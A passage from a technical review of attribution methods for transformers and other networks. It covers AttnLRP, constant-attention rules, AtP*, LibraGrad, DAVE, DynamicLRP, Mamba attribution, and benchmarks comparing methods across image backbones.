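| Llama 3.2 3B, verb's subject | 0.747 | 0.885 |

AttnLRP does better on every model except the two versions of GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the exception, since the models share most of their components.

The largest gaps may come mostly from parts of the network other than attention. Mixtral sends each token through selected "expert" layers, which involves another softmax and more products, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large improvement on Mixtral to these parts. Llama's fully connected layers also multiply activations together, and AttnLRP treats those products differently too. On the vision transformer, the rule for linear layers mattered much more than the attention rule. With constant attention, switching the linear layers from the ε rule to the γ rule raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06.

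### Comparison with leaving out one token

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a different reference. They used BERT models trained to classify film reviews from SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer reviews). They applied occlusion to text by hiding one token at a time, so that no other token could attend to it, and measuring how far the score of the predicted class fell. For each review, they calculated the correlation between these falls and each method's attributions, then averaged the correlations across reviews.

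They also removed tokens in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and subtracted one result from the other. Higher scores are better in all columns.

| Method | SST, correlation | IMDB, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
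| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, the constant-attention rule agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. On IMDB, the two were almost equal, perhaps because words in longer texts are more strongly correlated, as You et al. suggest.

Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference, though. In the removal test on IMDB, it scored less than half as high as either LRP method. One reason may be that a long review expresses the same opinion in many places, so hiding a single word changes little. The test also removed 16 tokens at a time, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing only one.

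The way of hiding tokens may also favour the constant-attention rule. When an experimenter hides token i from one head, the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to one. If m is the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, the head's output falls by

pᵢ · (xᵢ − m)

The constant-attention rule attributes pᵢ·xᵢ to the token, which is the same if m is zero. AttnLRP's expression contains the slope of the softmax, but neither of these does. This calculation covers only one head, and later layers can change the result, but it makes the better agreement less surprising.

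You et al. then replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with the constant-attention rule in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, the correlation changed as follows.

| Layers with constant attention | Correlation on SST |
|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 |
| 10 only | 0.32 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.52 |

Most of the gain came from the second half of the network. On IMDB, by contrast, holding attention constant in the first seven to nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but doing so only in the last two lowered it to 0.20. The results therefore don't support a general recommendation about which layers should have attention held constant. They also don't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the equal split at the product of weights and values, because the constant-attention rule removes both.

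### Equal splitting depends on the order of multiplication

A separate problem is that the equal split depends on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with the function x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, splitting the relevance in half at each product gives (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the result is (12, 6, 6). The Shapley value with a baseline of zero is 8 for each input in both cases.

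Some transformers use linear attention, which has no softmax, so a programmer can multiply the queries by the keys first, or the keys by the values first, without changing the function. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical attributions. However, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance did not make it agree with that reference.

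In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two products and fixes their order, so this particular rearrangement is not possible.

### When the softmax saturates

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a change, so it fails when the softmax is nearly flat at the current scores but not at the new ones. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid curve.

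Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens and the first one's score is higher by 6. The first token's attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975. If patching a key reduces the gap to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.50. The slope of the weight before patching is 0.9975 × 0.0025 = 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015. This is about 34 times too small, and a researcher looking for important components would probably miss this key.

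Patching in the other direction gives the opposite error. The slope at a gap of 0 is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that raising the gap to 6 will increase the weight by 1.5. The real increase is 0.50, since a weight can't exceed 1.

AttnLRP has the same problem because its softmax rule also uses the slope at the actual scores. If the scores are 6 and 0 and the second token's value is zero, half of the head's relevance goes to the attention weight. The softmax absorbs nearly all of that half, so only 0.7% of the head's relevance reaches the query and key together, even though making the two scores equal would halve the head's output.

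### How AtP\* recomputes the softmax

Kramár and colleagues repair attribution patching by calculating the change in the attention weights exactly. They use the gradient only for the layers after that:

Î(n) = (weights with n patched − weights on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂(weights)

For a query, the method combines the query from the other prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and recomputes the softmax. For a key, it keeps the clean query, replaces one key at a time with its counterpart from the other prompt, and recomputes the softmax. In the example, this gives the correct change in the attention weight, −0.50.

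Recomputing all the attention weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key changes only one score for each query and scales that query's other weights by a common factor, so a more efficient version needs no more computation than the attention layers of an ordinary forward pass. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less computation than two forward passes through the model.

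The full method, AtP\*, also corrects for effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so the two effects no longer cancel in every estimate. This requires an additional backward pass for each layer.

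Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test on the largest model, the clean prompt asked for Barcelona's country and the other prompt asked for Beijing's. They ranked every query, key, value and head output by its true effect and compared that rank with the estimated one. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often when patching changed an attention weight considerably. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of the errors, and the treatment of cancelling effects corrected some of the rest. The evidence is a plot of ranks, without a count of missed components.

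When averaging over many prompts, they recommend using only the softmax correction for attention components, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. For single prompts, they recommend the full method. They tested how well the method ranks components, but not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects, and they used only a few sets of prompts.

### Newer models

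The relevance patching method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues allows a constant-attention rule, but they did not use one in their experiments. They passed ordinary gradients through the softmax and changed only the rules for the other layers. The table shows the correlation with activation patching for attention outputs, on 100 prompts in which the model must identify who receives an object.

| Model | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
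|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 |

In GPT-2 Large, the estimate became accurate without any change to the softmax, so the softmax was not the main problem there. On Qwen2 7B, the largest model, the correlation stayed low, and it was also only 0.549 for the vectors between blocks and 0.622 for the outputs of fully connected layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that treating attention better could help, but they did not test this. They also did not patch queries and keys separately, although saturation causes the largest errors there.

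### When holding attention constant is harmless

The constant-attention rule shows what a head passed on, given where it attended, but not why it attended there. One prompt that Kramár and colleagues use is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Jessica". Suppose a head copies "Jessica" to the end of the sentence, and it attends to that name because the second "Michael" has changed the head's query. The rule correctly credits "Jessica" for the copied name. But it gives the second "Michael" no credit through the query, although replacing that "Michael" with another name could make the head copy something else.

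The rule is therefore mostly harmless when the change being studied would leave the attention weights about the same. It can also work well when a test only requires finding where the information came from. This may be why it did almost as well as AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL. In that model's cross-attention, the passage supplies the values, and the test is to find which word of the passage contains the answer.

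The rule can't show which queries and keys matter, because it assigns them all zero relevance by definition. AttnLRP assigns them some relevance, but very little if the softmax is saturated. If the attention weights differ considerably between the two prompts being compared, the softmax correction from AtP\* is the better choice, and activation patching can confirm the components it ranks highest.

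## Two general repairs: LibraGrad and DynamicLRP

The rules for layer normalisation and attention each repair one type of layer, so an engineer with a new architecture would have to find every layer that needs a repair and work out a rule for it. LibraGrad and DynamicLRP are meant to avoid this work. LibraGrad derives repairs for any layer that multiplies or divides activations, and DynamicLRP attaches LRP rules to the elementary operations that make up layers.

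### FullGrad and its completeness

Gradient × input leaves out whatever a network's biases add to the output. FullGrad includes it by multiplying each bias by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, call a function FullGrad-complete if the attributions to inputs and biases add up to the output:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

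They prove that convolutional networks have this property in three steps:

- **Locally affine layers.** Around the current input, such a layer computes Wx + b. Its derivative is W with respect to x and 1 with respect to b, so the attributions sum to Wx + b, which is the output.
- **Sums.** The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Adding the equations for two complete functions therefore gives the equation for their sum, which covers skip connections.
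- **Compositions.** Suppose y = f₁(x) and the output is f₂(y). Completeness of f₂ divides the output between y and the biases of f₂. Completeness of f₁ then divides y between x and the biases of f₁, and the chain rule supplies the correct derivatives.

For example, suppose one layer computes y = 2x + 1 and the next computes 3y − 2. At x = 1, the output is 7. FullGrad attributes 6 to x, 3 to the first bias and −2 to the second.

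A trained network of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and batch normalisation is therefore complete at any depth, except at ties. Mehri and colleagues say this explains why gradient methods succeed on such networks. Completeness is at most part of the explanation, because a complete method can still attribute the whole output to the biases. On the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, FullGrad attributes the whole output to the outer constant and nothing to x.

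### Products and quotients

Write S(f) for the FullGrad total, the right-hand side of the equation above. A function is complete if S(f) = f. If f₁ and f₂ are both complete, the product rule for derivatives gives

S(f₁·f₂) = f₂·S(f₁) + f₁·S(f₂) = f₂·f₁ + f₁·f₂ = 2f

The attributions add up to twice the output. For a quotient they cancel:

S(f₁/f₂) = S(f₁)/f₂ − f₁·S(f₂)/f₂² = f₁/f₂ − f₁/f₂ = 0

Layer normalisation is nearly a case of the second equation, so gradient × input loses almost all of the attribution there. Errors from products also multiply with depth. If ten consecutive layers each multiply two complete functions of the previous layer's output, the total attribution is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the final output.

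Doubling does the most harm when another path runs alongside the product. Mehri and colleagues give the example f(a, c) = a² + c, where c stands for a skip connection. With a = 3 and c = 10, the output is 19, with 9 from a² and 10 from c. Gradient × input attributes 18 to a and 10 to c, so it wrongly ranks a above c. In a single chain with no parallel path, the same error would scale every attribution equally and would not change the ranking. Mehri and colleagues therefore do not repair the softmax that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities. They tried several repairs there and found no meaningful improvement.

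LibraGrad repairs a product in one of two ways, both of which change only the backward pass:

- **Scaling.** If both factors are complete, multiply the gradient that flows into f₁ by a number a, and the gradient that flows into f₂ by 1 − a. The total becomes a·f + (1 − a)·f = f. LibraGrad uses a = ½.
- **Cutting.** If f₁ is not complete, hold it constant. The total is then f₁·S(f₂), which equals f as long as f₂ is complete.

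Scaling keeps some credit for both factors. Cutting gives none to an input that acts only through f₁.

Completeness does not determine the value of a, since any value gives the right total. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), a = ½ attributes 3 to each input, while a = 1 attributes all 6 to x₁. The best argument for ½ is that it gives the Shapley value, as AttnLRP's equal split does, but this argument comes from outside the theory.

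### Gated activations

Many transformers replace the ReLU with a smooth function that multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1. The SiLU is x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid, and the GELU uses the cumulative normal distribution as its gate. The gate itself is not complete, so the total is wrong by an amount that depends on x. For the SiLU, gradient × input gives

SiLU(x) · (1 + x·(1 − σ(x)))

This attribution is 3% too large at x = 5 and 27% too large at x = 1. At x = −2 it has the wrong sign, because the function outputs −0.24 but the attribution is 0.18. LibraGrad holds the gate constant, so the attribution equals the output at every x.

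The Llama models use SwiGLU in their fully connected layers. SwiGLU contains a gated activation and a product. It computes SiLU(u)·v, where u and v are two linear functions of the same input. With u = 5 and v = 2, the output is 9.93. Gradient × input attributes 10.27 to u and 9.93 to v, for a total of 20.20. LibraGrad treats the gate inside SiLU as a constant and halves both gradients, so u and v receive 4.97 each.

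| Operation | Total without repair | LibraGrad's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two complete branches, as in SwiGLU | Twice the output | Halve both gradients |
| GELU or SiLU | Depends on x | Hold the gate constant |
| Layer normalisation | Almost zero | Hold the denominator constant |
| Attention | Depends on the scores | Hold the attention weights constant |

Ali and colleagues had already derived the last two repairs as rules for LRP. LibraGrad adds a single argument for all four repairs and a way to use them in any gradient-based method. The repairs need no extra runs of the network.

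*Dual Path Attribution*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, presents a more specialised method for SwiGLU transformers. It decomposes and linearises the model so that one forward and one backward pass trace the flow of information to its components.

### Tests on eight model families

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on seven families of vision transformer and on MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention. In the main test, they covered parts of an image from most to least important and tracked how quickly the model lost its original prediction. Higher scores are better. The table gives average scores for the transformer ViT-B over four datasets of 1,000 images each: ImageNet, a harder ImageNet collection, X-rays and photographs of pets.

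| Method | Without LibraGrad | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| HiResCAM | 39.9 | 51.5 |
| Grad-CAM, summed over layers | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| AttCAT (gradients and attention weights) | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| GenAtt (gradients and attention weights) | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

For comparison, AttnLRP scored 40.6, integrated gradients 36.6, attention rollout 35.1 and a random ranking 26.9.

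The completeness theorem doesn't cover FullGrad+, so it doesn't explain why FullGrad+ scores so well. FullGrad+ calculates gradient × input at every layer, adds the results together and then adds the bias terms. In the example with 2x + 1 and 3y − 2, it would also include 3 × 3 = 9 for the hidden value y, so the total would be 16 although the output is 7.

FullGrad+ probably does better partly because it includes late layers. Rao and colleagues found that gradient methods do better on convolutional networks when they explain only the last few layers, and FullGrad+ scored higher than AttnLRP on ViT-B even without the repairs. Repaired gradient × input is a fairer comparison because, like AttnLRP, it traces the output all the way back to the input. Averaged over seven other transformers, mostly larger ones, it scored 45.1 and AttnLRP scored 44.9. The repairs clearly help FullGrad+, which rose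 from 40.6 to 64.2 on the same models, but its lead over AttnLRP also depends on adding up layers. Adding up layers is based on the assumption that a patch's vector in a late layer still represents that patch, although attention has by then mixed in information from other patches.

Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal, but a few of their own results contradict this. On the X-rays, the repairs lowered the score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6. On the transformer BEiT2-L, they lowered the score of TokenTM, another method that combines gradients with attention, from 39.6 to 38.3. In the first version of *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) also compared the maps with outlines of objects, and the score of the summed version of Grad-CAM fell from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT3-H and from 44.3 to 41.7 on SigLIP-L. However, agreement with outlines is weak evidence of accuracy,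 and most methods improved on most models in both tests.

The 2025 version adds a test on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird images designed for checking attribution methods. For FullGrad+ on ViT-B, the repairs raised six of the seven scores, including one from 44.5 to 91.1. The seventh stayed at 99.7.

### Which repairs matter

To find out which repairs are responsible, Mehri and colleagues left them out of FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, a vision transformer that uses SwiGLU.

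| Repairs | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except holding activation gates constant | 71.6 |
| All, but without the bias terms | 71.5 |
| All except halving in SwiGLU | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and layer normalisation | 61.2 |
| All except layer normalisation | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

Activation gates hardly matter. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the gates are often saturated, which fits the SiLU example, where the error was only 3% at x = 5. The biases don't matter much either, although completeness requires them.

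The layer normalisation rows show that the effect of one repair can depend on whether another is in place. When layer normalisation was left unrepaired, repairing attention lowered the score from 61.2 to 49.9. An engineer who repairs only the easy layers could therefore get worse attributions than one who repairs fewer layers.

A separate check measured how far the attributions were from summing to the output. The average error over the seven transformers was 11.0 for ordinary FullGrad, 13.6 for AttnLRP and 6.2 for integrated gradients with 50 steps. FullGrad with the repairs had an error of 0.0 on every model. Because the theorem guarantees this, the result confirms that the code is correct but isn't further evidence that the attributions are accurate.

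The largest error in the comparison was 1,233.1, for Ali and colleagues' method on EVA2-S. AttnLRP's error on the same model was 2.2. Repeated doubling of relevance in the SwiGLU layers is a likely cause, because AttnLRP divides relevance equally at products and Ali and colleagues' two rules don't cover products. It can't be the only cause, because their method also had large errors on other models.

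### DAVE and the artefacts of image patches

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector. Pixel-level attribution maps often show a grid that follows these patches, and other patterns caused by how attention routes information. These patterns look much the same from image to image, so the reader learns little from them about a particular prediction.

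DAVE begins by writing each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, plus a bias:

F(X) = L(X)·X + B

By the product rule, the derivative has two parts. One is L(X), the transformation that the layer applies to this input. The other is how L would change if the input changed slightly. Wróbel and colleagues drop the second part because it can vary sharply between nearly identical images. To do this, they hold attention weights, normalisation denominators and activation gates constant. They arrive at most of LibraGrad's repairs, but their goal is stability instead of completeness.

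The grid remains after this step. To remove it, DAVE averages over slightly altered copies of the image:

1. Add a little noise to the image, and shift or rotate it slightly.
2. Compute the combined transformation W of the whole network for this copy.
3. Undo the shift or rotation on W, so that it lines up with the original image.
4. Repeat with other alterations, average the results and multiply by the original pixels.

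Shifting an image three pixels to the right moves the evidence for "cat" but not the patch grid. Shifting the attribution map back returns the cat to its original position but moves the grid out of place. Combining the maps from many copies, each shifted by a different amount, therefore strengthens the cat's outline and blurs out the grid.

A completeness check can't detect the grid patterns that DAVE addresses, because attributions with such a pattern can still sum exactly to the output. FullGrad+ would not reveal them either, because the hidden layers have only one vector per patch and so add no detail finer than a patch to the map.

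The grid may not be an error, because a vision transformer does treat a pixel differently depending on where it falls within a patch. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that these components contribute to the model's behaviour. Removing them assumes that evidence should move with the image. The resulting map is easier to read, but it describes how the network treats a range of similar images, and its values need not sum to the output for the original image. In one example, DAVE highlighted the same features after a rotation of 5° and a small shift, while AttnLRP did not. DAVE's averaging directly favours it in this comparison, so the example is not evidence that its map is more accurate.

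### How DynamicLRP works

LibraGrad still requires someone to find the products and divisions in a network and replace them. *Always Keep Your Promises* introduces DynamicLRP, which automates this step for LRP. When a network runs, software such as PyTorch records each elementary operation, such as an addition, a matrix product or a softmax, as a node in a computation graph, which it uses later to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations and applies them node by node, from the output back to the input. It needs no information about the layers the operations came from.

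The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed for gradients. The derivative of u + v is 1 with respect to both terms, so the graph doesn't store u or v. But LRP needs both values to divide the relevance between the terms.

DynamicLRP solves this by postponing the division:

1. At a node that lacks the values it needs, the algorithm creates a record called a promise and continues along each branch without passing on any relevance.
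2. On the way it notes the operations it passes, such as a transposition or a change of shape.
3. When it reaches a node that stores a value, it repeats the noted operations forwards from there to recover the missing value.
4. Once all the branches have supplied their values, it divides the relevance and sends each share down its branch.

Every branch eventually reaches a stored value, because it ends at an input or a parameter of the network.

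Skip connections can block this search. The algorithm normally waits at a node until relevance has arrived from every later operation that uses the node's output. Two branches of a promise may then each be waiting for relevance that can arrive only after the other has finished. DynamicLRP breaks the deadlock by letting the search for values continue before the relevance arrives. It also saves the paths it finds, so later runs on the same model can skip the search.

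Engineers can alter a model without writing new rules. Adding small trainable components to Flan-T5-large for fine-tuning increased its node count from 5,713 to 10,897, but the altered model used operations that already had rules.

*Always Keep Your Promises* reports that 99.99% of the 31,465 nodes in 15 image, text and audio architectures had a rule. Another version of the abstract gives 99.92%, which would leave about 25 nodes without one. But in the detailed count, only one node lacks a rule, in the speech model Wav2Vec2.

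### Coverage is not accuracy

High coverage lets the backward pass reach the input on almost any of these models, but it doesn't guarantee that the attributions will be right. Gradient × input also covers every node of a transformer, because ordinary gradients have a rule for every differentiable operation, but it loses nearly all the relevance at a layer normalisation.

The developers tested accuracy on fewer models. They adapted two tests from Achtibat and colleagues, a perturbation test and a check of whether the highest-rated token belongs to the correct answer. Higher scores are better. The middle column shows results for existing LRP software with rules written for particular layers.

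| Model and test | Integrated gradients | Specialised LRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B-16, photographs | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, answer token | 0.438 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| RoBERTa-large, answer token | 0.353 | not supported | 0.937 |
| Flan-T5-large, answer token | 0.798 | not supported | 0.951 |

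DynamicLRP matched or beat the specialised software on VGG16, ViT and BERT, but scored 15% and 18% lower on Llama. The claim in *Always Keep Your Promises* that it "matches or surpasses specialised implementations" is therefore not true of every model tested. Its result for Flan-T5-large is close to the 0.94 that Achtibat and colleagues reported for AttnLRP on the larger Flan-T5-XL.

The developers say DynamicLRP scores lower on Llama because it spreads relevance over more tokens, while AttnLRP produces sharper peaks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the test uses only the order of the tokens, and a flatter distribution with the same order would receive the same score. DynamicLRP must have ranked some tokens differently, and less well by this measure.

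The answer-token scores also depend on how often the model answers correctly. If a model gives the wrong answer, an accurate attribution may highlight the words of that answer, which counts as a failure in the test. When the developers checked against BERT's own answers instead, DynamicLRP scored 0.986 and the specialised software 0.805.

Rules for elementary operations do not solve two older problems. The user still has to choose settings such as γ, which the developers set to 1 for the linear layers of Llama and 0.001 for the question-answering models. The attributions can also depend on how a programmer wrote the network. DynamicLRP has rules for attention written as one combined operation and for attention written as two matrix products with a softmax between them. Unless the rules for the parts combine into exactly the rule for the whole, two programs that compute the same function will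 receive different attributions.

### State-space models

Mamba is a good test of a general method because it replaces attention with a different mechanism. It belongs to the state-space models, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry information forward in a running state h:

hₜ = Aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ·xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains, Bₜ controls how the current token enters the state, and Cₜ controls how the layer computes its output from the state. Mamba computes all three from the current token. Repeatedly substituting the first equation into itself turns yₜ into a weighted sum of the current and earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the input, much as in attention.

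LibraGrad's argument about products implies that gradient × input gives the wrong total here. Each term of the sum multiplies the token by B and C, which are linear functions of tokens. If A is fixed, every term is a product of three complete factors, so the attributions sum to three times the output. With a single token x = 2 and B = C = x, for example, the output is 2³ = 8 and gradient × input gives 2 × 12 = 24. Holding A, B and C constant would restore the total, but, as with constant attention weights, a token would get no credit for its influence on what the model retains or reads out.

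*MambaLRP* (2024) traces unfaithful explanations to specific components of Mamba that break conservation, and gives LRP rules designed to restore conservation. DynamicLRP runs on Mamba without special code and has a rule for each of the 3,421 nodes in the 130-million-parameter version. Its developers did not include Mamba in their accuracy tests, so those tests don't show whether its general rules work as well on Mamba as rules made for that architecture.

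Conserving relevance has not settled which rules are best for Mamba either. *MambaLIFT* (2026) presents a competing method for VMamba, a version of Mamba for images. It compares the method with MambaLRP on 1,000 images by replacing pixels in order of attribution. When pixels were replaced with the mean colour, MambaLIFT separated important from unimportant pixels better than MambaLRP on both VMamba models tested. In further tests, it was not consistently better across the two models.

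## Benchmarks that change the architecture and keep the method

Most of the tests so far compared several attribution methods on one network at a time. To find out whether a method stays accurate when the architecture changes, researchers have to apply it to many networks and score it the same way on each. Two benchmarks of image classifiers do this. One mainly tests whether a method highlights the object, and the other tests whether it predicts the effect of deleting part of the image.

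### Eight backbones

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, published in August 2026 by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, applies 13 attribution methods to eight backbones that differ in how positions in an image exchange information. The methods explain each network's predicted class on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects.

| Backbone | How positions exchange information |
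|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutions only |
| ViT-B/16 | Softmax attention among all patches, with a class token |
| Swin-B | Softmax attention within small windows (windowed attention) |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced set of keys and values (spatial-reduction attention) |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within local blocks and across a sparse grid (multi-axis attention) |
| MobileViT-v2 | A mixture of convolutions and attention |
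| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Linear attention |

Windowed and linear attention both take less computation than standard attention, which compares each of N positions with every other and so computes N² scores. Windowed attention compares only positions in the same window, and Swin shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread from one window to another.

Linear attention still covers the whole image but has no softmax. It replaces the exponential of each score with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function such as the ReLU. The output at position j is

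yⱼ = φ(qⱼ)·[Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ] / (φ(qⱼ)·Σᵢ φ(kᵢ))

The two sums are the same for every j, so the layer computes them once and reuses them at every position. Computation therefore grows with N instead of N².

### Pointing at the object

In the pointing game, a method succeeds on an image if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the object. The boxes in this benchmark cover 59% of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61.

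| Backbone | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM does well on the first six backbones, but on EfficientViT-B2 it does worse than random points. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, also fails on ViT-B/16. Integrated gradients falls almost to chance on four transformers but recovers on the last three backbones.

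Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 attribution methods that run on every backbone and compared the rankings for each pair of backbones. The mean rank correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where identical rankings give 1 and shuffled rankings give about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. They conclude that rankings transfer only weakly between backbones.

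Much of the failure to transfer comes from two closely related methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, especially on linear attention. In the published scores, the mean correlation is about 0.63 among the six backbones other than EfficientViT, but about −0.02 between those six and the two EfficientViT models. Leaving out Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ raises the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to about 0.87, and the mean over all pairs from 0.35 to about 0.60.

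An earlier benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It compared 17 methods on three image classifiers, two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using 20 metrics, none of which measured localisation. Rankings usually carried over between architectures, except for LRP and the methods related to Grad-CAM. The benchmark used different LRP rules for convolutional networks and transformers, which may partly explain LRP's change in rank.

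Rankings can also differ between convolutional networks. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) removed pixels in order of attribution and ranked eight methods by the effect on the network. They compared the rankings for each pair of ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19 on three datasets, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. Only 2 of the 18 comparisons gave a rank correlation above 0.8. The ranking hardly changed between checkpoints late in one training run, so the differences between networks are probably not just noise.

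*Does Explainability Transfer?* includes only one convolutional network, so it can't show how much its rankings would differ between two convolutional networks. In the published scores, the two EfficientViT models have a correlation of only about 0.67, although they share a design. A correlation well below 1 between a convolutional network and a transformer is therefore weak evidence that the architecture change caused the disagreement.

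### Scoring against exact outlines

The pointing game is too easy on these photographs. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92, because almost any compact map that peaks near the centre will hit a large central box.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the game, included a baseline that always points at the centre to guard against this. It also reported results for a difficult subset, which *There and Back Again* (2020) describes as images in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and an object of another class is present.

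Both precautions affect the results. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), pointing at the centre scored 69.6% on Pascal VOC photographs but only 42.4% on the difficult subset. Excitation Backprop scored 77.1% and 56.6%, so its lead nearly doubled on the difficult images. Nishankar and colleagues compare their methods only with random points. Pointing at the centre would probably score higher than 0.61, since the objects are usually central.

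They do include a stricter measure, the share of attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average, so an uninformative map would score 0.18. The table shows Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and VarGrad, which repeatedly adds noise to the image and measures how much the gradient varies.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
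| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

On this score, Grad-CAM drops from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51 on Swin-B, 0.60 on MaxViT-S and 0.55 on MobileViT-v2. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones. Grad-CAM still fails on EfficientViT, so the choice of localisation measure doesn't explain that failure. Nishankar and colleagues calculated this score for only six methods, which did not include integrated gradients.

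### Proposed causes of the failures

EfficientViT's last feature map is a 7 × 7 grid, the same size as Swin's, so a lack of spatial detail can't explain why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues argue that linear attention makes the features more uniform because every position uses information from the whole image. In 20 images, the activity in EfficientViT's last feature map varied about half as much between positions as in Swin's (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56). When the values in the map are nearly equal, the highest one can easily be in the wrong place.

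Access to the whole image can't be the full explanation, because ViT-B/16 has it too and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there. The flatness is a better candidate, since all positions in a linear attention layer use the same summary. But EfficientViT and Swin also differ in other ways, and no experiment changed the flatness alone.

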